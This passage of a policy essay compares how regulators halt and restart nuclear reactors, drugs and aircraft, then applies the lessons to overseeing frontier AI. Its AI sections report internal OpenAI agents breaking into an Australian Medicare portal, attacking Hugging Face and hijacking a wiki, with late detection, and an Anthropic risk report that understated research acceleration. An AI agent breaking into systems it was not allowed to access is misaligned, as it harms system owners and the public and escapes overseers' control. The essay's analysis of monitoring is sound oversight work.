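German law, like American law, allows officials to skip a hearing in some circumstances, but Hesse had little basis for claiming an emergency. Four days passed between the government's announcement and the orders, and the ministry was in contact with RWE during that time. Biblis B presented no urgency, because RWE had planned to keep it shut for maintenance until 22 May. The ministry therefore had two months to hear the company before the reactor could pose the danger in question. The ministry could also have held the hearing later, while the case was in court,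 but it did not.

The inquiry's account suggests that the problems of substance were more serious. In the ministry's discussions, officials did not think the events in Japan applied directly to Biblis. Its nuclear specialists raised legal concerns, and the final draft of the order contained no safety justification of its own. The federal environment ministry had supplied the reasoning, because German states regulate reactors on the federal government's behalf. Hesse's governing parties later blamed the federal ministry for the errors of substance. They also noted that most of the public and of the state parliament had supported the shutdown, but that support gave the court no reason to uphold it.

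The ruling did not restart either reactor. The orders had expired in June 2011, and a new law permanently closed all eight reactors that August. The Kassel court let the case continue only because RWE seriously intended to claim damages and had some prospect of winning them. In August 2014 RWE sued Hesse and the federal government for about €235 million.

### How the grounds compare

| Halt | What linked the reactor to the danger | Evidence about the reactor itself | Challenge |
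|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Its own staff and managers | Confirmed reports of sleeping over five months | The owner prepared a restart plan |
| Millstone, 1996 | Its own managers | Departures from the licensed design, retaliation against staff | The owner agreed to independent checks |
| Computer code, 1979 | The same faulty software | Recalculated stresses at Beaver Valley only | The designer proposed milder measures, which the NRC rejected |
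| Babcock and Wilcox, 1979 | The same design | A known weakness in the steam generators | A campaign group sought a wider halt and failed |
| Biblis, 2011 | Another reactor's accident | None specific to Biblis | Courts ruled the orders unlawful |

The evidence was strongest in the computer-code case, even though no accident had happened. Anyone with the right software could repeat the calculations, and the error affected equipment at plants that could be identified. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had good evidence of what the operators were doing but could only guess how much it raised the chance of an accident. It is also hard to set limits on the use of evidence about managers. The NRC sensibly applied it to every reactor under the same management, but had no comparable way to decide how bad management must be before a plant has to stop.

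The German government had the weakest grounds for a shutdown. It ordered a safety review of all 17 reactors but allowed nine of them to run in the meantime, so the review did not depend on a shutdown, unlike the search for cracks at Davis-Besse. The government could have defended stopping the older reactors by showing that they were less able to withstand floods, earthquakes or a loss of power, but the Hessian order did not include that argument.

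The Biblis orders are also the only ones in the table that a court examined, so the American orders may look legally stronger than they were. American owners had less reason to sue, because they needed the NRC's permission to restart and the agency had told them how to get it. The owner of Surry, for instance, had to recalculate the stresses with a sound code and strengthen any pipes that failed. RWE could not restart Biblis this way, because the ministry had identified no defect for it to fix.

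## Halts by agreement

Many companies stop before they receive an order, because they will need the regulator's permission to restart. The NRC also prefers an agreement when it can get one. It has seldom ordered a running reactor to shut down, but between January 2000 and April 2011 it issued about 195 confirmatory action letters, which record what a company has agreed to do about a safety problem, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Use of Confirmatory Action Letters* (2012). Such an agreement can include keeping a reactor shut, though some of the letters dealt with lesser matters, such as a broken lock at a medical facility.

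### San Onofre and the confirmatory action letter

On 31 January 2012, operators at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, shut down Unit 3 because a tube in one of its year-old steam generators seemed to be leaking. Southern California Edison, which ran the plant, found that tubes had unexpectedly worn down by rubbing against each other. It pressure-tested the 129 most worn tubes and eight failed, so they might not have held in an accident such as a broken steam pipe. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling, and its tubes also showed unexpected wear, though not from rubbing against each other.

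On 23 March, Dietrich (2012) told the NRC in Edison's *Steam Generator Return-to-Service Action Plan* what the company would do before restarting. An NRC regional administrator went over the commitments by telephone three days later and signed the *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012) the next day. Under the letter, both reactors would stay shut until Edison had investigated the wear, explained why they would be safe to run, and received written permission to restart.

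The letter gave the NRC control over when the two reactors, which had already been off for weeks, could restart. Legally, it only required Edison to keep the agency informed, for example if the company could not do something it had promised. The NRC could still issue an order making the promises binding. If Edison broke one, the NRC could order a halt after finding that it no longer had reasonable assurance of public safety. The agency had needed the same finding to shut Peach Bottom in 1987, so a broken promise would not have given it a new legal ground. But the finding would have been easier to defend because Edison had already agreed in writing that the tubes needed attention.

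Southern California Edison got a list of conditions for restarting its plant from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had not accused it of breaking any rules. In Edison's *NRC Sends Plant a Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012), the company's president welcomed the letter as "a formal step in the process of restarting".

The NRC can make an owner's promises directly enforceable by putting them in a confirmatory order, as it did at Millstone. Under its enforcement policy, the agency agrees on the terms with the owner before issuing such an order (NRC, 2025).

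### Consent decrees

The FDA can obtain enforceable promises from a company through a consent decree, a settlement that becomes a court order when a judge signs it. The agency cannot close a drug factory by its own order, so the Justice Department has to sue on its behalf. If the company is willing to settle, the two sides submit an agreed decree to the judge. A company that later violates the decree is in contempt of court, and the judge can punish it without first deciding whether its products are dangerous.

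FDA consent decrees often let the agency stop production again by letter, and the company must comply before it can dispute the order. While the decree lasts, the FDA can therefore halt that company quickly, a power Congress never gave it over the whole industry. The company avoids a trial, usually admits no wrongdoing and learns what it must do to resume production. Abbott, for example, accepted a decree in 2022 to reopen an infant formula plant. Lawyers may need months to agree on the text, so a decree is better suited to controlling how a company resumes production than to stopping a sudden danger.

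### The request to withdraw ranitidine

On 1 April 2020 the FDA asked every manufacturer of ranitidine, a heartburn medicine best known as Zantac, to withdraw it immediately. The drug could contain NDMA, a contaminant that probably causes cancer. The FDA had learned of this from independent laboratory tests in summer 2019. That September it warned the public but did not yet have enough evidence to advise whether people should stop taking it. Later tests showed that NDMA built up as ranitidine aged, and that warm storage increased the buildup.

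Many of the samples that the FDA tested had acceptable levels of the contaminant, but Janet Woodcock, who headed its drug centre, explained that the agency did not know how people might have stored the drug, or for how long. This uncertainty was a good reason to withdraw all of it, because patients could not tell a safe packet from a contaminated one, but it would have been an awkward basis for an order. The health secretary would have had to describe a gradual rise in cancer risk as an imminent hazard. The FDA could also have asked courts to let it seize contaminated stock, but it would probably have had to prove its case batch by batch. A request required neither an imminent hazard nor a court case, and could go to every manufacturer on the same day.

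Companies also stood to lose little more by agreeing. They had recalled most versions of ranitidine the year before, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA orders all ranitidine products pulled from the market* (2020), and patients could switch to similar medicines in which the FDA had found no NDMA. That headline wrongly called the FDA's request an order, though many customers probably saw little difference between the two.

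### Boeing 777s with Pratt and Whitney engines

On 20 February 2021 an engine on a United Airlines Boeing 777 failed soon after take-off from Denver and scattered debris over a residential area. Fortune (2021) reported that two fan blades had fractured. The next day FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson said he had told his staff to issue an emergency airworthiness directive, which would probably take some aircraft out of service, according to ch-aviation (2021).

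After the United incident, Japan suspended flights by 777s with the same type of engine. Freed and Shepardson (2021) report in *Boeing recommends airlines suspend use of some 777s after United incident* that United voluntarily parked the 24 it was flying, and that hours later Boeing recommended that other airlines do the same. On Monday Korean Air said it had grounded the six it was still flying. According to Dawn, South Korea's transport ministry was waiting for the FAA to act before instructing the country's airlines.

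On Tuesday evening, the FAA (2021) issued a directive requiring airlines to scan the hollow fan blades for internal cracks before the next flight. Previously, the engines had needed this inspection only once every 6,500 flights. United's aircraft had already been on the ground for about two days, so the FAA could take time to choose a suitable inspection without leaving passengers at risk.

The halt caused unusually little disruption. Of the 128 aircraft with these engines, 59 were already in storage. United also knew that a directive was coming, so by acting early it gave up only a few days of flights. Boeing had reason to be cautious too, because regulators had only recently let the 737 MAX fly again.

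### Hamaoka

On 6 May 2011, eight weeks after the Fukushima accident began, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric Power, without ordering it, to close the Hamaoka nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. He asked the company to stop the plant's two running reactors and not to restart a third. The other two had already closed permanently. Kan cited a government estimate of an 87 percent chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 would strike the region within 30 years. He wanted the reactors to stay shut until Chubu had built a seawall and other defences.

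A reporter asked Prime Minister Naoto Kan about the legal basis. Kan replied that there was none and that he had "simply made a request" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Opening Statement by Prime Minister Naoto Kan*). He said he would try to persuade Chubu if it refused.

Chubu maintained that Hamaoka was safe. World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* reports that the company calculated a tsunami would reach no more than six metres above sea level, and that sand dunes of 10 to 15 metres protected the plant. Its board nevertheless agreed to the shutdown on 9 May, three days after the request. A senior Chubu official told the Asahi Shimbun that the request carried "the weight close to an order" (*Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*). The government had some leverage. The day before Kan's announcement, industry minister Banri Kaieda had told Chubu that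 he would not approve its plan to restart the third reactor in July, according to CNIC, an anti-nuclear group.

Unlike the German government at Biblis, Kan had evidence about the specific site. If the earthquake was equally likely in every year, it had about a 13 percent chance of happening during the roughly two years needed for the new defences. But Kan did not estimate how likely the earthquake was to cause a meltdown. Chubu put the extra fuel for replacement power at about 250 billion yen a year, or 500 billion over two years. If a meltdown would do 20 trillion yen of harm, the closure was worth that cost only if the earthquake had at least a one in five chance of causing a meltdown. Fukushima had made a chance that high easier to believe, and an accident that contaminated Tokyo would do far more harm, but nobody made the case for closure by comparing costs and risks this way.

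In return, Kaieda assured Chubu's president that the plant could restart once the safety work was complete, and promised to consider financial support, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Chubu Electric agrees to shut Hamaoka nuke plant* (2011). Chubu Electric Power says in *Measures to a request for suspension of operation at Hamaoka* (2011) that it sought such assurances to protect its customers, neighbours and shareholders from excessive loss.

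Hamaoka has still not restarted. Japan tightened its safety standards after Fukushima, and Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 for reviews of two of the reactors. The new regulator suspended those reviews in December 2025 after a whistleblower's tip, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). An independent committee later concluded that staff under pressure to restart the plant had been manipulating earthquake data since about 2012. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the company withdrew both applications in September 2026. Chubu gave the industry minister an improvement plan in November, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). Kan's request explains only the start of this closure, but Kaieda's assurance meant little once a different body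 was deciding on restarts under different rules.

### How a possible order shapes the bargain

Suppose a cable-car operator would lose 100,000 by closing a lift voluntarily for a week. An order would cost it 160,000, because of bad publicity and a slower reopening. If staying open without an order would cost nothing, the operator should agree to close only if the chance of an order is above 62.5 percent. If staying open without an order would instead cost an expected 40,000 in lawsuits, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

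A regulator can therefore get agreement either by making an order more likely or by making refusal more expensive. A public warning can make refusal more expensive even if the regulator cannot order a halt. After the FDA's announcement about ranitidine, a manufacturer that kept selling it would have had trouble defending that decision to a jury. As with recalls, a company that agrees also keeps some control over the timing and the announcement.

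A regulator that secures a halt by agreement does not have to spend time preparing a case or risk losing one. It can also act on evidence that might not support an order. But the threat of an order affects what each side concedes. FirstEnergy offered an earlier shutdown date for Davis-Besse within hours of learning that the NRC had drafted an order. Edison, which the NRC could also have ordered to halt, accepted the agency's control over its restart without any promise of money. Kan had no power to order a halt, and his government offered Chubu a route to restart and possible financial help.

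### Objections to informal halts

Agreements can be hard for outsiders to follow. The NRC published the San Onofre letter, but the public seldom sees the negotiations behind such letters. The NRC itself struggled to track the letters. Its inspector general's auditors found more than NRC offices had reported, and no office kept the complete list that the agency's manual required. Without good records, the NRC could not quickly tell whether companies had kept their promises. The auditors recommended a central tracking system, and NRC managers agreed. The system would fix the record-keeping but would not make the negotiations public.

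An agreement also gives a court little to review. The company can refuse to agree and force the regulator to justify an order, but neighbours and customers cannot. At San Onofre, the campaign group Friends of the Earth argued that the NRC was in effect changing the plant's licence through the letter process, so the public had a legal right to a hearing. NRDC, an environmental group, warned that otherwise NRC staff and plant owners could shut the public out of safety decisions.

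In May 2013 a board of administrative judges partly agreed with Friends of the Earth, according to the NRC's *ASLB* (2013). By then Edison was asking to run Unit 2 at partial power, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and the board held that the process had effectively become a licence amendment. Edison soon gave up on restarting either reactor, and NRC staff asked the commissioners to vacate the ruling as moot.

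The dispute was mainly about the restart, and critics of the industry could still value the NRC's letter as a way to keep the reactors shut. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *San Onofre Unit 2 Steam Generator Root Cause Report* (2012), which was sent to the NRC as a letter, commended the agency for using that tool. A sensible compromise would be to let officials and companies agree quickly on a halt, but to hold a public hearing before a restart that changes how the plant operates.

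Negotiation can also leave a dangerous product in use. The San Onofre reactors were off while the NRC and Edison settled the terms, but the Davis-Besse reactor kept running under terms its owner had negotiated. The 777 case suggests that it is better to stop the aircraft first and then have experts work out what inspection they need. If a company will not stop while it negotiates, the regulator should set a short deadline and have an order ready.

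Pressure without legal authority is harder to defend, and this includes White House requests to AI companies. Chubu's directors appear to have considered whether shareholders could hold them responsible for losses from complying with a request that they had no legal duty to obey. Kenji Sumita, a nuclear engineer, told the Asahi Shimbun that the government's grounds were hard to understand and that Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission should have discussed them. Kan could reply that the law had not anticipated the danger and that Chubu was free to refuse. However, the company's need for government approval to restart its third reactor limited that freedom.

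RWE was able to sue Hesse, and won, because the ministry had issued a formal order. Chubu had no order to challenge because Kan had only made a request. A government that doubts its legal case therefore has a reason to request a halt instead of ordering one, even though a company most needs a court's protection when the legal case is weak. A legislature could discourage this by requiring officials to put such requests in writing, with their evidence and the legal power they would use if the company refused. Under that rule, Kan could have supplied his evidence but could not have cited a legal power, because he had none.

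## Inspectors and monitoring

Regulators learned of many of the dangers described so far from other people or from companies. A tip revealed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, and Merck's own trial settled the question of Vioxx's safety. The NRC took months to learn of the faulty pipe calculations at Beaver Valley, but only days to act on them. The power to halt quickly is of limited use if regulators learn of a danger late, so they also station inspectors on site, require companies to report trouble, and search medical or operating records for signs of harm.

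### The NRC's resident inspectors

A resident inspector is an NRC employee who works full time at a reactor site. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, traces the programme to a trial between 1974 and 1976. NRC staff then compared five arrangements, ranging from inspectors who travelled from regional offices to an inspector in every control room 24 hours a day. They recommended full-time inspectors on site, without round-the-clock cover. The first 20 started in fiscal year 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident.

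Each US nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC counted about 150 of them in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear workers' safety concerns. A federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires plants to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees".

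Congress worried from the start that inspectors who saw the same people every day would lose their objectivity. The NRC discourages inspectors from socialising with plant staff and limits how long they can stay at one site. The limit was originally three years, rose to five in 1981 and is now seven. Cost was a major reason for the extensions. In 1983 the NRC estimated that an inspector lost about $7,700 by moving, and in 1997 it expected to save $1.75 million by suspending the five-year limit for two years.

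The limit may matter less than it seems, because many inspectors leave early. In November 1997 the average resident had been at the current site for 1.4 years, and the average senior resident for 2.1. Twenty-two percent had left the programme in the previous year. Callan reported that the NRC was filling vacancies with people who had never worked there. Inexperience was therefore probably a bigger problem than friendship with the plant's staff.

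Inspectors have caught serious problems before they led to an accident. In 2010 the NRC found that Fort Calhoun, a plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska, was not ready for a severe flood. The owner disputed the finding but improved the plant's flood defences, and in June 2011 the river surrounded the plant.

Inspectors have also missed the significance of evidence in plain view, such as the acid deposits at Davis-Besse. At Peach Bottom, an inspector in the control room at night would have noticed the sleeping operators, but one who worked days in an office down the corridor might not have. Training is part of the problem. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a former NRC instructor recalls a new graduate who did well in a course on boiling water reactors and was promptly sent to a plant with pressurized water reactors.

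### Fewer inspections and fewer staff

On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted to shrink its inspection programme. The vote, changes made in 2025 and proposed security changes together cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, so most of the lost hours are those of visiting specialists. The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that many inspections find very little.

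That argument does not cover every cut. Some inspections check whether a company finds and fixes its own problems, and Millstone's main failing was that it did not. These inspections produced more findings than any others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC still cut them from four inspectors every two years to two every three years, which reduces the number of inspectors sent per year by two thirds. It also raised the threshold for recording minor findings. The number of findings will therefore fall even if plants get no safer, which will make it harder to tell whether the cuts were a mistake.

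Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* quotes an NRC employee as saying that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but thought inspectors would miss more problems and more staff would leave.

The NRC's *August Senate EPW Request* lists 2,885 employees at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in January 2025. Over the next 16 months the agency lost 510 people and hired 59, commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The net loss was about 16 percent of staff, and Crowell said the most experienced people had left. Congress had given the agency new powers to hire directly and pay more, but GAO's *Nuclear Power* reports that the agency had used neither by July 2026.

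In its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), the NRC requested $892 million and the equivalent of 2,606 full-time staff for fiscal year 2027, which is 8 percent less money and 7 percent fewer staff than the year before. The request would cut the inspector general's budget by 24 percent. That would also weaken oversight of the NRC itself, because the inspector general's office investigates the agency's decisions, as it did with Davis-Besse.

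### Boeing's delegated staff

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every detail of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. The Boeing employees understood the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, but Boeing paid and promoted them. According to the House Transportation Committee, 39 percent of respondents to a 2016 company survey reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do this work and prohibited companies from interfering with the people doing it.

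After the door plug blew out in January 2024, the FAA put more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its fuselage supplier and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. Its administrator, Michael Whitaker, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on paperwork audits. The FAA eased its oversight slightly in autumn 2025, when it raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft. FAA inspectors issue them in alternate weeks, which lets the agency compare its own results with Boeing's.

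### How the FDA hears of harm

The FDA relies on others to monitor drug trials because it cannot put an inspector beside every patient. Many large trials have a monitoring board, a group of outside experts who can see which patients are receiving the drug while the trial is still running. Merck was following such a board's recommendation when it stopped the trial that led it to withdraw Vioxx. Sponsors must also tell the FDA within seven days if a drug is suspected of causing an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction. This requirement works only if someone checks that sponsors follow it. Gene therapy researchers largely ignored their reporting duties before Jesse Gelsinger's death.

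Once a drug is on sale, manufacturers must pass on the reports of side effects they receive to the FDA, but doctors and patients mostly report voluntarily. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching medical data to catch side effects that go unreported. This system became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records and run the FDA's queries on them, so the agency can compare millions of patients without holding their files. Like the search of British records for Vioxx, Sentinel works best when someone already suspects a particular harm.

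In March 2025 the health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time employees. It said the cuts would spare product reviewers and inspectors, but both groups depend on other staff for data, travel and administration.

### Who watches frontier AI

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the president can legally require them to. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, a little over 1 percent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current annual budget request.

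A June 2026 executive order added voluntary classified testing for up to 30 days before release. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. CISA had already lost a third of its staff.

Britain's AI Security Institute started with more money (£100 million in 2023, for the task force it grew out of), but it too relies on developers' cooperation. It found that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network with some reliability, according to Ball and Frazier. The EU AI Office has a firmer legal position, because the European Commission, of which it is part, can demand documents from developers and access to their models. In 2024 the Commission planned a staff of about 140 for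 the office, but many of them work on funding research and promoting AI.

Tests before release can also come too late. Developers use their newest models internally for months, and an agent can do damage during training or testing, before there is a product to submit. To see that activity, inspectors need access to the company's own records, which companies have so far given mainly to outside evaluators they invite.

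### METR inside Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. It lists about 25 technical staff. It is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies and their employees, though companies do give it free use of their models.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or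 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

The access let METR compare the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's view that the public document understated the acceleration, something nobody could have established from that document alone.

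However, readers have to take much of the main finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that redactions had taken place and describe what kind of evidence was missing.

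Anthropic's reason for withholding the details is plausible, and a safety advocate might welcome it, since publishing them could accelerate the whole industry. But it only supports keeping the evidence from competitors, not from a regulator. Drug companies routinely give the FDA trade secrets that it is not allowed to publish. There was no agency to which METR could give a full version, and METR had no power to act on one itself.

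### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

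OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Officials noticed the email the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the prime minister's office around 19 September. Of the roughly 92 days before that office was told, 54 passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, another 29 passed before it told anyone in the government, and the government took the remaining nine or so.

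The damage seems to have been minor. The agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach within days and reported it, a regulator would have had grounds to ask whether similar runs should stop until someone had secured them. That might have prevented a second attack in July, when other OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also didn't notice the Hugging Face attack until after it was contained, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

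A third case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, had a different cause. The company confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters had reported it, though Nolan (2026) writes that some employees had known for weeks. A resident inspector whom employees could approach in confidence might well have heard about the wiki, but would probably have missed the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's own staff had not yet found it.

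### Access, numbers and independence

| Who watches | Access | Numbers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | By law, the same as plant employees | About 150, at least two per plant | Government employees, limited to seven years at a site |
| Boeing's delegated staff | Full, as employees | About 1,500 around 2019 | Boeing pays them |
| CAISI | Voluntary | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Government body |
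| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023 | Government body |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and model access | About 140 staff planned in 2024 | Part of the European Commission |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews, by invitation | About 2.5 people for 11 weeks | Donors pay, but Anthropic could redact the report |

METR's visit to Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, roughly a quarter of what two resident inspectors do at a single reactor site each year. It also ended in October, whereas resident inspectors stay at their site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluators embedded in the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has supported giving them employee-like access, according to Chan and Huamani. That is close to the NRC's standard for its inspectors, except that the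 access is voluntary and a company can withdraw it. Proposals to license outside verifiers for AI could give such access a legal basis.

Employee-like access would still not be enough, because nobody can read billions of agent runs. An inspector at an AI company would also need the right to search the company's logs, as in Sentinel, for example to find any agent that got into a system without permission. The company could keep the logs, just as insurers keep their patients' records under Sentinel. The inspector would also have to report to someone with the power to stop the runs, just as the NRC's resident inspectors report to an agency that can shut down reactors.

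## What must be shown before operation resumes

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX because two crashes might have had the same cause. Before it could fly again, Boeing had to show that no single failure in the redesigned system could stop a crew from landing safely. Returning a halted product or activity to service usually requires much more evidence than halting it did, and the owner has to supply most of it.

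Requiring operators to prove safety is less unfair than it may seem. In the cable-car example, the director should close the forty lifts when the chance of a bad clamp rises above 5 percent and reopen them only when it falls below 5 percent, so the operators have to make the director at least 95 percent sure that the clamps are sound. But the same reasoning requires the regulator to keep weighing the cost of staying shut, which the NRC is not allowed to do when adequate protection is in question. This is probably one reason some reactors have stayed shut for years.

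### The 737 MAX

The summary in FAA (2020) lists seven problems that had to be solved before the MAX could fly again. Three concerned the MCAS software. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors instead of relying on one, and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS now acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it leaves pilots enough control to recover with the control column alone, which the old version did not always do.

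The weakest part of the FAA's forecast after the Lion Air crash was its optimism about pilots. Another change addressed this by requiring Boeing to ensure that safe flight did not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure.

The FAA did not delegate approval of any MCAS changes to Boeing staff. More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full time. The agency also set up an advisory board of specialists from NASA, the Air Force and elsewhere, none of whom had helped to certify the original aircraft. Even so, most of the test data came from Boeing. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator tests and did about 50 hours of its own.

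Regulators increased the pilot training they required during the review. An FAA board tested an early version of the new software and provisionally decided that pilots needed only ground lessons. The software was then revised several more times, and in September 2020 the board repeated the evaluation with regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe, using airline crews of varied experience. This time the regulators required simulator sessions, including one in which a sensor fails during take-off. If the FAA had lifted the grounding after the first evaluation, pilots would have returned without that practice.

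The FAA published its proposed conditions in August 2020, received about 230 comments, and answered them in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). Families of people killed in the Ethiopian crash wanted at least three sensors, so that the computer could identify a faulty one. The FAA replied that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS, so switching it off was enough. That is a good answer about MCAS, but other systems on the aircraft use the same sensors. EASA later got Boeing to agree to make the sensor data more reliable, first on a new model, the 737-10, and then on MAX aircraft already in service.

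The FAA approved the new design on 17 November 2020 and began lifting its order the next day, The Air Current counts, 616 days after grounding the aircraft. For American aircraft already in service, the order stayed in force until a new airworthiness directive replaced it on 20 November. Before flying each aircraft, its operator had to:

- install new flight-control and display software
- add the revised emergency procedures to the flight manual
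- separate wires that control the stabiliser
- test both sensors
- make a test flight without passengers.

The order had stopped the whole fleet at once, while the directive released aircraft one by one as operators finished the work. Foreign aircraft could enter American airspace immediately. The FAA said it would restrict them under the Chicago Convention only if their own country did not require the new design or something equally safe. This was much closer than the 2019 ban to what the court had demanded in *British Caledonian*.

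### The DC-10, the 787 and the MD-11

The DC-10 returned to service after 37 days with strict inspections instead of a new pylon. Days before the FAA lifted the suspension, one of the final inspections found a crack in the engine mount of a United Airlines aircraft, The Press reported in *Finding of new crack may delay DC10's return* (1979). The crack raised doubts about the return, but finding it was also some evidence that the inspections could detect cracks in time.

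Boeing did not know why the 787's batteries had overheated, so it designed a remedy that would work whatever the cause. It put more insulation between the battery's cells, enclosed the battery in a steel box and added a pipe to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA required these changes in April 2013, about 100 days after the grounding and long before the NTSB finished its investigation. In January 2014 a cell overheated in a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the damage stayed inside the box. Containment lets a product return to service before engineers fully understand why it failed, but they must know what the failure looks like and where it will happen.

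The MD-11 returned to commercial service on 10 May 2026, six months after its grounding. Investigators had found fatigue cracks in a part that joined the engine to the wing. FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that the FAA approved a Boeing procedure that requires airlines to replace a structural component on each aircraft before flying it. FedEx plans to fly the MD-11 until 2032, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*, while UPS has retired its own.

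A month earlier, Rep. McGarvey's office had urged the FAA in a letter to ground the type permanently, citing its structural deficiencies and declining use. The concern about structure is reasonable, because a new part removes the known cracks but provides little evidence about the condition of the rest of an ageing aircraft. The decline in use is a weaker argument, because although banning a smaller fleet costs less, a smaller fleet also exposes fewer people to the danger.

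### The complete response to a clinical hold

To get a clinical hold lifted, a sponsor must send the FDA a complete response, which addresses every deficiency in the hold letter. Congress gave the agency 30 days to reply in writing (FDA, 1998). The division director must either lift the hold or give reasons for keeping it.

A clinical hold shifts the burden to the sponsor. A new trial can start after 30 days if the FDA does not respond, but a held trial can resume only after the FDA tells the sponsor it may.

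The FDA's 30-day review of a sponsor's response begins only when the response is complete. Under *SOPP 8201*, the internal procedure of the FDA's biologics centre, a clinical hold continues if the response leaves a deficiency unresolved or reveals a new one, so a sponsor can answer every original objection and still need another round. If the sponsor takes 60 days to prepare each response and the FDA takes 30 to review it, three rounds last nine months.

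### The NRC's restart panels

When a reactor has shut down because of poor performance or a serious event, the NRC can appoint a panel to oversee its restart. The panel usually includes managers from the regional office and headquarters, along with the plant's senior resident inspector. The NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023) sets out the procedure.

The panel draws up a restart checklist, which records each problem, its cause, the owner's remedy and the inspection that confirmed it. The panel can add any inspection finding rated above green, the lowest of the NRC's four risk levels (green, white, yellow and red), even if the finding had nothing to do with the shutdown. It can also add a breakdown in how the company finds and fixes problems. The owner must commission an outside review of its safety culture. The panel assesses that review and may conduct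 its own.

The panel holds a public meeting near the plant and recommends whether to allow the restart. The regional administrator normally decides, with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters. If the commissioners ordered the shutdown, they may have to approve the restart themselves. The panel usually keeps watching the plant for another three to six months, and the region may put inspectors there around the clock during start-up.

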